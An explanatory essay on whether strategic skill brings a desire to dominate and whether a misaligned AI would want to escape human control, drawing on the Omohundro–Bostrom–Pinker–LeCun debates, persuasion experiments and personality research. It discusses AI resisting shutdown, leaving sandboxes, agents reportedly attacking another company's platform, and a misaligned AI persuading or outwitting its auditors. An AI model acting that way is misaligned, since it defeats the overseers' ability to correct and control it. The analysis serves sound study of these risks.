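# Would a misaligned AI want to escape human control? Strategic skill and the desire to dominate

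## The question and the dispute behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about how likely one is, and much of the disagreement concerns motive. Sceptics doubt that a machine would want to rule anybody. People who worry about a takeover usually answer that it need not want to, since power could be useful to a machine whatever its purpose. Both claims can be true, because the first is about wanting power for its own sake and the second is about using it to achieve other goals.

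### Agents, training and misalignment

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal by acting, observing the result and using it to choose its next action. Most agents in use in 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or somebody stops it. Several agents can share a task by sending each other messages.

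Such systems are already formidable. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a coordinated attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. So the question of what motivates AI agents applies to software that people are running now.

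An agent's dispositions come from training, not from code that developers write line by line. A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the parameters to make the model better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of human text. In the process, the model learns grammar and facts, as well as how people argue, bargain, flatter and scheme. After this stage, it can continue a text in almost any voice but has no settled character.

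Later stages narrow the range. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times. A human rater, a second model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, gives each attempt a score. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score reflects only what the scorer can detect, so if raters prefer answers that sound confident, training favours sounding confident, whether or not the answers are right. The procedure also changes behaviour without producing a written goal that a developer could inspect.

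A misaligned AI is one whose goals or dispositions differ, slightly or greatly, from those its developers intended. It need not be malicious or even very sophisticated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an everyday example in a 2019 online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Social media companies had built systems to select whatever content drew the most clicks. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that his company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as a concession that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system and had been lucky to be able to change it.

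In the clicks example, the software did what its objective specified, but the objective was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. Misalignment can also arise when the objective is fine. During training, a model may learn a different habit that earns the same rewards as the intended one, and the difference shows only when circumstances change.

Talking about a machine's "goals" can suggest that it has human feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warned against reading human passions into machines. In this debate, a system has a goal if its choices reliably steer toward some outcome even when the obstacles change, whether or not it feels anything.

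### What human control consists of

Human control of an AI means that the people responsible for it can monitor it, correct it, retrain it or shut it down. People or other programs monitor an agent by reading the record of its actions and any reasoning it writes out before acting. Correction can be as simple as interrupting a task or withdrawing a password. Retraining changes the AI's parameters and so may change what it pursues. Shutting an agent down means ending the processes that run it. Developers also usually test an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from the open internet.

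Escape is any act by which an AI removes itself from human control, such as copying its own parameters to an outside server, disabling a log, resisting shutdown, or leaving a sandbox to look something up. Some of these acts are much more serious than others. An agent that leaves a sandbox while engineers can still cut its power has escaped only one layer of control. The motives can also differ. An agent might leave its test environment to be free of its developers, if it had such a goal, or because leaving was the fastest way to finish a task.

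### Two questions in one

The title question has two parts. The first is whether strategic skill brings with it a desire to dominate. Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions well when the result depends on what other agents do. Generals, good negotiators and good poker players have it. A desire to dominate is a final goal of controlling others or overriding their preferences, which means the agent pursues this for its own sake.

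The second half is whether a misaligned AI would have reason to escape human control even without such a desire. Escape would then be an instrumental goal, one the AI pursues because it helps with another goal.

An AI can have reason to resist human control without any desire to dominate people. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so by its own standard, letting that happen is one of the worst things it could do. A robot clever enough to work this out will act to prevent it. The robot does not desire to dominate its owner, because it places no value on the owner's obedience. It resists being turned off only because it wants to keep playing chess, and this gives it no reason to restrict an owner who never goes near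 the switch.

A small change to the robot's goal changes the second answer. Suppose the robot aims only to find the best move in the current position. It then places no value on future games, and once it has found the move, it has no reason to care whether it is switched off. It may play chess exactly as well as the first robot, and neither robot has a desire to dominate. They differ in whether the goal extends into a future that the robot needs to be around for. Much of the dispute is about which of the two robots real AI systems resemble, and whether their developers can choose.

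### How the dispute developed

The lecture accompanied a paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro disputed the assumption that a system with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Because that task falls to designers, the paper is more a warning about careless design than a prediction.

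Four years later Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom thought an AI that placed no value on its own survival might still have reason to secure it, if its goal extended some way into the future. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that tempts people to act against their better judgement. He observed that people wouldn't normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing one helps them achieve many of their other aims.

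The best-known objection came from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he argued that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed goals like deposing one's masters to natural selection in a particular species of primate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. Omohundro had perhaps invited this criticism by telling his audience that the chess robot would behave like a sociopath. Bostrom had not invited it, since he had himself argued that intelligence does not determine final goals. On that point he and Pinker are much closer than the tone of the debate suggests.

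They disagree about means, which Pinker discussed more fully in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He distinguished the fear that machines will enslave people in a quest for domination from a newer fear, that they will subjugate people by accident while single-mindedly pursuing some goal people gave them. He rejected both. He thought the newer fear was self-refuting, because it requires engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. In 2015 he also put human-level AI at "the standard 15-to-25 years away" and expected gradual progress, with people making adjustments at every stage.

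In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the sceptical case to a wide readership in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They wrote that people overestimate the danger of an accidental takeover because they conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance, and that AI systems never went through the evolution that gave animals a survival instinct. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell replied there that even without emotions, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee could have reason to disable a person who might switch it off.

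LeCun replied that he understood the argument, but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would be deadly too, he said, so manufacturers fit brakes. Zador doubted that attacking people would be a sensible plan even for a machine whose only goal was coffee, because people would fight back. Russell answered that companies put the wrong objectives into machines all the time, and that nobody yet knew how to write down the right ones.

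Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the 2019 debate "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem". He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. By then the argument had moved far from the article that started it. Russell had never claimed that intelligence produces a desire for power, and LeCun was now defending the quality of future safeguards.

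Bengio is now worried himself. In May 2026 he warned of machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks, went further in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments. In an interview that Ma summarised, Hinton predicted that an AI much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". It would do so in pursuit of subgoals derived from the goals people gave it. Hinton did not think this required ill will, and thought that even a very benevolent superintelligence might push people aside when its mission required it.

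LeCun, who has since left Meta to start his own company, was unmoved. In an interview for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), published on 1 October, he called the incidents totally preventable. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, made a similar argument three days later in Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He blamed the break-in on bad engineering by a company that had let its agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them to do so. He regarded superintelligence as a term from science fiction.

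LeCun and Hinton describe the agents similarly. LeCun says they were carrying out instructions, and Hinton says their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Neither says the agents want to rule. LeCun infers that better containment will deal with the problem. Hinton fears that containment will fail against systems more capable than the people containing them, and he wants independent evaluators to test models under government authority.

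Pinker's dispute with his critics resumed in the same weeks. On 20 September Alexander, a co-author of the 2025 takeover scenario *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, but in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he stood by the claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied on 6 October. He began with capability, listing occasions since 2019 on which, by his account, Pinker had doubted that AI models would keep getting more intelligent. This is a fair criticism of the forecast of slow progress, but it doesn't address the point about motives. On 23 November Pinker published another long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. Four days later, Pinker was the guest on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions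 Don’t Add Up* (2026). Its programme notes include the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

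## Skill at strategy and the motive to override others

"Desire for power" can mean many different things, which makes it hard to say whether intelligence brings it. People who get their way at others' expense may be good at it, be inclined to do it, or enjoy it. Circumstances may also push them into it, or they may not be thinking about the others at all. An AI could harm people in any of these ways, and each would need a different remedy.

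### Five things that look alike

An agent's skill is how well it does when it tries. This includes the strategic skill of a general or a poker player, and also manipulative skill, which is the ability to change what others believe or choose by bypassing their judgement, for example by inventing a deadline or faking sympathy. AI researchers call such skills capabilities and measure them by setting tasks and counting successes.

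The same researchers call a disposition to use the skill a propensity. A propensity shows only when the agent has a choice, so the test is how often the agent outmanoeuvres people when it could just as well leave them alone.

An agent has a desire to dominate if it would still want control over others after getting everything else it wanted. An agent with only an instrumental reason to take control would lose interest as soon as it could reach its goal some other way. An instrumental reason depends on the agent's goals and situation, so an agent can have one without noticing it.

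Indifference means giving no weight to what others want. When an indifferent agent learns that somebody objects to its plans, it changes them only if the objection will harm its own interests.

A chess engine has great strategic skill and little else. The best engines beat every human player but, like the robot that cared only about its current move, would gain nothing by controlling people. An engine also gives no weight to what its opponent wants, which is harmless because it can only choose moves.

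Hostage negotiators set out to override what another person wants. They may spend hours feigning patience and trading small concessions until a gunman leaves a building he meant to stay in. They are skilled at this, do it readily and have an excellent reason to take control of the situation. But they also want everyone to survive, including the gunman, and they go home once he surrenders. Their methods don't come from a desire to dominate people.

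The loyal general is a harder case. This general commands an army, outwits the enemy and obeys an elected government. Perhaps the general has no wish to rule, or perhaps the general would like to rule but expects a coup to fail. The general would behave the same way in either case until a good opportunity for a coup came along.

An agent can understand people's wishes very well and still be indifferent to them. A con artist's trick works because he knows exactly what the victim wants. Most con artists are presumably after money, and one who would be just as happy to take it from an unlocked drawer has no desire to dominate. One who turned down the easy money for the pleasure of fooling somebody would be closer to having that desire.

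Finally, a builder who paves over an anthill has the least interest in those affected of anyone in these examples, but does them the most thorough harm. The builder needs no skill at dealing with ants and has no wish to rule them, and would have built next door, leaving these ants alive, if that plot had been cheaper.

### A chatbot that persuades on instruction

Some of the best evidence on AI's skill at influencing people comes from experiments in which researchers told the AI what to argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell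 them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

Compared with the neutral chat, members of the public moved opinion 4.7 points further, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it 8.3 points further. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years raised about 7 pence more per person, and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

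The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters did not improve significantly. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Without these limits, it answered almost instantly, wrote about 294 words at a time, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

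Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. Giving people arguments appeals to their judgement, but giving them more claims than they have time to check, some of them false, partly bypasses it. Either way, the AI was skilled, since it matched coached champions even when slowed down. Its advantage over them at full speed seems to have come from the number of claims it made, not from special insight into the person it was talking to.

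The experiments provide no evidence about the models' motives. The researchers assigned the models their side of each argument and instructed them to persuade by providing information. One model, ChatGPT-4o, argued for policies in some conversations and made small talk in the comparison group, as instructed. No model could choose to leave a participant's opinions alone. To test motive, researchers would have to give a model that choice and something to gain by persuading, then observe what it did.

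The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That makes lasting mass persuasion look harder than the headline result suggests. The fading is less reassuring about another risk the researchers mention, that a misaligned AI could persuade the people auditing it, because an auditor would need to stay persuaded only until the audit was over.

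### Are clever people more manipulative?

If skill at strategy brought with it a motive to override others, the link should show up in people, whom psychologists have tested in large numbers. Much of the relevant research concerns the "dark triad", three personality traits that involve disregard for others. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people, with few moral scruples. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. All three are closer to a disposition to exploit people, for whatever purpose, than to a desire to dominate them.

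O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found support for neither of two opposite hypotheses about intelligence and exploitation. The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts that intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because intelligence makes it easier to get away with behaving badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts the reverse, because less intelligent people might manipulate others to make up for failing to succeed by more respectable means.

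*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), a later analysis of 143 studies, reached much the same conclusion, except that more psychopathic people scored slightly lower on intelligence tests. The impulsive, law-breaking side of psychopathy accounted for this. The side a strategist would need, superficial charm and manipulation, was unrelated to intelligence. Michels also warned against the common assumption in this field that people who tend to manipulate others must be good at it.

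General intelligence is only a rough stand-in for skill with people, so studies of social abilities are more relevant here. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pools studies of how well people recognise and manage their own and other people's emotions. Another meta-analysis, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, covers cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) compiles correlations between mental abilities and dozens of personality traits, some from more than 400,000 people. The table gives the main results. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

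| Source | Ability | Trait | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Boyle and colleagues | General mental ability | Each dark triad trait | 10,313 people | −.05 to .03 |
| Michels | Intelligence | Machiavellianism | 1,901 people | .02 |
| Michels | Intelligence | Psychopathy | 34,253 people | −.08 |
| Stanek and Ones | General mental ability | Machiavellianism | 3,247 people | .01 |
| Stanek and Ones | General mental ability | Dominance | 418,630 people | .09 |
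| Stanek and Ones | General mental ability | Compassion | 357,568 people | .21 |
| Stanek and Ones | Fluid ability | Machiavellianism | 1,070 people | .15 |
| Miao and colleagues | Emotional intelligence | Machiavellianism | 4,748 people | −.29 |
| Miao and colleagues | Emotional intelligence | Psychopathy | 5,725 people | −.17 |
| *Cold hearts and dark minds* | Cognitive empathy | Machiavellianism | 10 studies | −.09 |
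| *Cold hearts and dark minds* | Cognitive empathy | Psychopathy | 11 studies | −.23 |

Most of these numbers are tiny. Dominance here is a personality trait, roughly a tendency to be forceful and take charge. A correlation of .09 means that intelligence accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in dominance. Of two people picked at random, the more intelligent would be the more dominant about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

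The best support for the evil genius hypothesis is the figure for fluid ability, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This figure comes from only three samples, but among 72,153 people, Stanek and Ones also found a correlation of .10 between Machiavellianism and skill at spotting patterns. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a study by Kowalski and colleagues that found a similar link with fluid ability and attributed it to Machiavellians' tactical and analytical skills.

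However, the same tables show that people with higher fluid ability also scored slightly higher on a separate trait, being non-manipulative, with a correlation of .07 among 71,738 people. It would be odd for good reasoners to be both more Machiavellian and less manipulative. Most likely the questionnaires measure somewhat different things, and effects this small depend on which one a researcher picks.

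The figures for emotional intelligence are larger, partly because Miao and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. These figures suggest that people inclined to manipulate others are, if anything, worse than average at reading them. But many psychologists regard empathy as part of emotional intelligence, and callousness is part of the dark triad, so some of the negative correlation follows from the definitions. Cognitive empathy is less affected by this overlap because it doesn't require caring about anyone, and its link with Machiavellianism is much weaker. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a literature review, lists studies whose correlations between cognitive empathy and the triad as a whole range from −.24 to .44.

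A more serious problem is that researchers usually measure these traits by asking people about themselves. A skilled manipulator has good reason to lie on a questionnaire about manipulation, and is likely to be good at it. O'Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that answers on Machiavellianism and psychopathy can be distorted in this way. If the cleverest Machiavellians are the best at hiding their motives, studies could miss a real link between skill and motive.

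Some evidence doesn't depend on manipulators being honest about their success. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people and found that more Machiavellian and more psychopathic people did their jobs worse. This counts against the idea that manipulators are generally skilled operators, though it doesn't rule out a small group who are highly successful.

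Sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's suffering, may be the trait closest to a desire to dominate. In a sample of 701 people, the website Clearer Thinking found a correlation of −.24 between IQ and sadism. One sample is limited evidence, but this one doesn't support the idea that clever people are crueller.

Among people already disposed to manipulate others, skill may affect how much they do it. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* describes a study that tested how well German and Chinese participants could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Among the German women, those with higher Machiavellianism scores used more emotionally manipulative tactics, but only if they were average or better at reading emotions. The study found no significant link among those who were poor at it. The interaction was only marginally significant and appeared in one subgroup, so it needs replication.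 But it is plausible, since playing on people's feelings requires being able to tell what they feel.

If that pattern holds more widely, skill makes an existing motive more effective without making the motive more common. A gain in an AI's persuasive ability would then not be evidence of a worse disposition, but it would make the consequences of getting the disposition wrong more serious.

### Getting to the top without intimidation

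Research on status suggests that it is unsafe to infer, as people often do, that somebody in charge has a desire to dominate, because there is more than one way to gain status. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich use "dominance" for the part of social hierarchy that comes from aggression, threats and intimidation, and contrast it with prestige, the status people earn through competence or by benefiting others. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, a research review, the two are largely independent, and both are effective ways to gain status in small-scale traditional communities as well as in North America.

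Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They recruited 30 groups of five people from sports clubs, bands, chess clubs and other existing organisations in Cornwall, England. Members answered a 40-question general knowledge quiz alone and then together. Each group then voted for someone to represent it in a bonus round with a £500 prize, and the members rated one another.

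People who had more influence on the group's answers got higher ratings for both dominance and prestige, but neither rating tracked how much a person knew. When money was at stake, the groups tended to nominate their best scorers, even though nobody had seen the individual scores. So forceful people swayed the discussion, but the groups could still recognise competent people and choose them for a particular job.

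A general knowledge quiz does not measure strategic skill, and the dominance scale combines several notions that this section has separated. One item measures whether a person "enjoys having control over other members of the group", which is close to a desire to dominate. Another measures willingness to use aggressive tactics, a disposition that could serve almost any goal. The study is therefore better evidence of how people gain influence than of why they want it.

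In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes that heads of state, not physicists, run the world, and that their power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. On this view, training an AI to be very good at coding does little to make it powerful.

Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, and says a digital mind could have whatever drives and skills a politician has. One commenter replied that the physicist and the politician are separate people only because no human has all of their abilities, whereas an AI could combine them and thousands of copies could cooperate. That is a fair objection to treating human specialisation as a safeguard, but it doesn't establish what an AI with those abilities would want.

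### Elephants, orangutans and brilliant employees

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador draw evidence from animals as well as people. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Among orangutans, which live mostly alone, females do not seek dominance and males occasionally fight over access to females. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence.

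The comparison between the sexes is the strongest part of this argument. Male and female elephants are the same species and have much the same brain, so a large difference in how they compete is unlikely to come from a difference in intelligence. This shows that high intelligence can exist without a struggle for rank, but not how often the two go together, because LeCun and Zador chose two species that suited their point. They also say that intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, and that fact about evolution needs its own explanation.

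LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. This is almost certain to be true, since very few people are the smartest at anything. It is more informative that clever people don't seem to be less ambitious than others. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of .05 between general mental ability and ambition among 46,473 people. That supports the modest claim that intelligence and ambition have little to do with each other, and LeCun and Zador need only that claim for their argument.

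LeCun has since compared future AI to a brilliant employee who has no wish to dominate anyone. Such employees exist, and plenty of scientists work happily for managers less clever than they are. But the example has the same weakness as the loyal general. An employee may leave the boss in charge out of contentment, because the boss's job is unappealing, or because a plot to take it would probably fail. Even a contented employee with no desire to dominate may deceive the boss, for instance by hiding a delay that would get a favourite project cancelled, and the boss then loses some control.

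All of these examples also concern how animals and people treat their own kind. The fear about AI is closer to a fear about how one species treats another, and rivalry for rank is a poor guide to that, because elephants with no interest in hierarchy can still flatten a farmer's crop.

### Harm without hostility

Orangutans are also a good example for the other side. All three species are critically endangered. People have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil, and have also hunted them and killed them for raiding crops. Hardly anyone involved wanted to rule orangutans. The animals were in the way of loggers who wanted wood and farmers who wanted a harvest.

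People who worry about AI takeover often argue from cases like humans' displacement of other species. A desire to dominate explains very little of that displacement, and without it very few more animals would have survived. Some of the harm came from indifference. Some of the killing was deliberate, but even when farmers exterminated wolves, they did it to protect their livestock.

Weak evidence for a desire to dominate is therefore not evidence of safety. The studies of elephants, quiz teams and Machiavellians address only one possible source of harm. Harm can also come from an agent that acts on a large scale, gives little weight to what others want and is too strong for them to stop. Greater capability increases both the scale of an agent's actions and its strength, whatever its attitude.

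The analogy has weaknesses. People design AI systems, train them on human writing and reward them for doing what people ask, whereas ants had no part in designing builders. Training would have to fail very badly to produce an AI as indifferent to people as a builder is to ants, and a slightly misaligned AI might be nothing like that. People are also not wholly indifferent to other species, since they set up nature reserves and pass laws against cruelty.

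Compassion has the largest correlation with general mental ability in the table above, at .21, but this is weak evidence that intelligence makes agents kinder. For fluid ability alone, Stanek and Ones give a correlation of −.05 with compassion. Any link in people also depends on a capacity for compassion that humans already have, so it gives no reason to think that intelligence would create that capacity in a system that lacked it.

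Indifference alone also doesn't give an AI a reason to escape human control. The builder does not need to escape from the ants, because they have no control over the building work. If the ants could revoke the building permit, and were likely to do so if they found out about the plans, the builder would still have nothing against them but would have a reason to hide the plans or put the permit out of their reach. People who can shut down an AI are in a similar position to those ants.

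## Why strategy seems to go with hostility

Psychologists have found almost no link between people's mental abilities and their readiness to exploit others. Yet most people would probably picture a master strategist as someone with an enemy. One explanation is that people mostly see strategy in contests, which gives them an unrepresentative sample of strategists.

### The argument from where people see strategy

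People notice strategic skill mainly in war, politics, business and games. These activities have losers and usually an audience, so a clever move is easy to recognise. A school timetabler who schedules 60 teachers without clashes also has to anticipate what dozens of people will do, but that skill gets little attention. Patel, the podcaster who distinguished intelligence from power, thinks games like Diplomacy and Go have primed people's intuitions, because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Players of Diplomacy typically win by making alliances and then breaking them.

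Fiction may strengthen the impression that strategy goes with hostility. Owen (2014), in *Strategy Is For The Bad Guys*, complains that popular stories present strategy as something bad men do. The heroes of Harry Potter and The Lord of the Rings face enemies so evil that there is nothing to negotiate. Owen says audiences have to turn to the gangsters of The Godfather or the corrupt policemen of The Shield to see characters work out how much violence will get them what they want. These are one critic's examples, not a survey, but they fit the stock figure of the scheming villain.

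Contests also attract people who want to win. Someone who hates beating others has little reason to run for office. Most competitors presumably want the prize, the salary or the fun of playing, but anyone who wants control over people for its own sake has much more reason to go into politics than into timetabling.

People in a contest have to act as if they care about winning, even if they don't. A general who would rather not be at war still has to deceive the enemy about where the attack will come. A gentle candidate may have to run harsh advertisements or lose to someone who does. An onlooker who sees only the deception and the advertisements could easily attribute them to character.

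If all this is true, the strategists people know about will often want to dominate, even if strategic skill and the desire to dominate are unrelated. This would be a selection effect, a false or exaggerated pattern caused by which cases people observe.

### A thousand agents

Some invented numbers show how big the effect could be. Suppose 20 per cent of 1,000 agents are skilled strategists, 10 per cent want to dominate others, and the two traits are independent. Then 200 agents are skilled, and 20 of those want to dominate. Suppose also that agents who want to dominate seek out contests, so observers notice the skill of 80 per cent of those 20 but only 10 per cent of the other 180. Observers would then know of 34 skilled agents, and 16 of them, or 47 per cent, would want to dominate, compared with 10 per cent of all skilled agents.

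| Skilled agents | Number | Share noticed | Number noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to dominate | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Do not want to dominate | 180 | 10% | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 17% | 34 |

Observers notice 34 strategists, of whom 16, or 47 per cent, want to dominate. Among all 200 skilled agents the figure is 10 per cent, the same as among unskilled ones. The observers are right about each agent they notice, but they miss the other 166 skilled agents, of whom only 4 want to dominate.

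The result depends on how much more noticeable dominators are. If a share p of skilled agents want to dominate, and observers are r times as likely to notice them as the rest, the share among noticed strategists is pr / (pr + 1 − p). Here p is 0.1 and r is 8, which gives 0.8 / 1.7, or 47 per cent. If dominators were only twice as noticeable, the figure would be 18 per cent. Nobody has measured r for human strategists, so the example shows only that skill and the desire to dominate can seem strongly linked when they are not.

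More experience doesn't help, because somebody who studied 3,400 famous strategists, drawn in the same way from 100,000 agents, would again find that 47 per cent wanted to dominate and would be more confident in that figure.

The example also leaves out the pressure to act tough. If half of the 18 peaceful strategists fought hard enough for observers to mistake them for dominators, the apparent share of dominators would rise to 25 out of 34, or 74 per cent.

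### Strategy without an enemy

Strategic skill is useful whenever others' choices affect the result, even if none of them is an opponent. When a phone call drops, both people want to resume it, but if both ring back at once, each finds the line busy. Each has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which the players succeed or fail together.

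Similarly, a teacher choosing an example has to predict what a pupil already believes and how the pupil might misunderstand, and succeeds only if the pupil does. A dispatcher sending lorries to a flooded town has to predict which bridge other relief agencies will use and avoid jamming it. Both tasks take the foresight that people admire in generals, but the dispatcher uses it to prevent a traffic jam rather than to defeat an opponent.

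Most situations mix shared and opposing interests. The American economist Thomas Schelling built his theory of strategy on these mixed cases, which fall between pure coordination, as when two people try to reconnect a dropped call, and the zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, explains that he treated even war as a bargaining problem. In most wars, both sides would prefer some outcomes, such as a limited war, to others, such as mutual ruin.

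In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short piece looking back on his best-known book, Schelling listed situations the book covers, including wars, strikes, price wars and blackmail, but also traffic jams, child discipline and self-discipline. A parent and child who argue about bedtime want different things, but neither wants the argument to last all night.

Even specialists can overlook this. In the preface to a new edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of class struggle and nuclear strategy who admitted, after reading the book, to having known that conflict could coexist with common interest but having assumed that the two were separable, not parts of a single structure.

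In such mixed situations, aggression is often bad strategy. Many animals settle disputes over food or mates without a serious fight, and a stag will often give way to a rival, because an injury could do more harm than winning would do good. The more intelligent side also doesn't always win. If two drivers head straight for each other and one sees the other throw the steering wheel out of the window, the one who can still steer has to swerve, no matter how intelligent either of them is.

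An AI could therefore become very good at strategy by scheduling deliveries or tutoring children, without having an opponent. Learning this way would give it no desire to dominate anyone. But the skill could be useful against people if the AI had a reason to oppose them, because predicting what a pupil will misunderstand is similar to predicting what an inspector will miss.

### Could the link be real anyway?

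Showing that the usual evidence is biased removes a reason to believe in a link between strategic skill and the desire to dominate, but it doesn't rule one out.

The bias could also run the other way. People who want to dominate others have good reason to hide it, and the best of them may never become known as strategists. If observers noticed the skill of only 5 per cent of skilled dominators but 10 per cent of other skilled people, they would find 1 dominator among 19 known strategists, about half the true rate of 10 per cent.

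A fair test would choose people without regard to their success in contests, then measure both skill and motive. The personality studies come much closer to this than biographies of generals. Their near-zero correlations are a better reason than the selection effect to doubt a strong link between skill and motive.

But those correlations compare people with one another, so they can't reveal a link that all people share. One hypothesis in biology is that competition for power in complex social groups drove the evolution of intelligence. This would explain LeCun and Zador's remark that intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. On this view, competitiveness and intelligence evolved together, and nearly everybody inherited some of both, whether or not the most intelligent people are also the most domineering.

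AI systems have no such ancestors. A post on Defence in Depth, a strategic-studies blog, argues that an AI's chances of reproducing would not depend on its social status, so it would not need to guard its prestige jealously. That is a good reason to expect AI motives to differ from human ones. However, language models learn from text by people who do guard their prestige, and the companies that make them compete fiercely.

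### Natural selection or dog breeding

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will give AI the undesirable traits that evolution gave animals. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers and rival companies copy whatever works.

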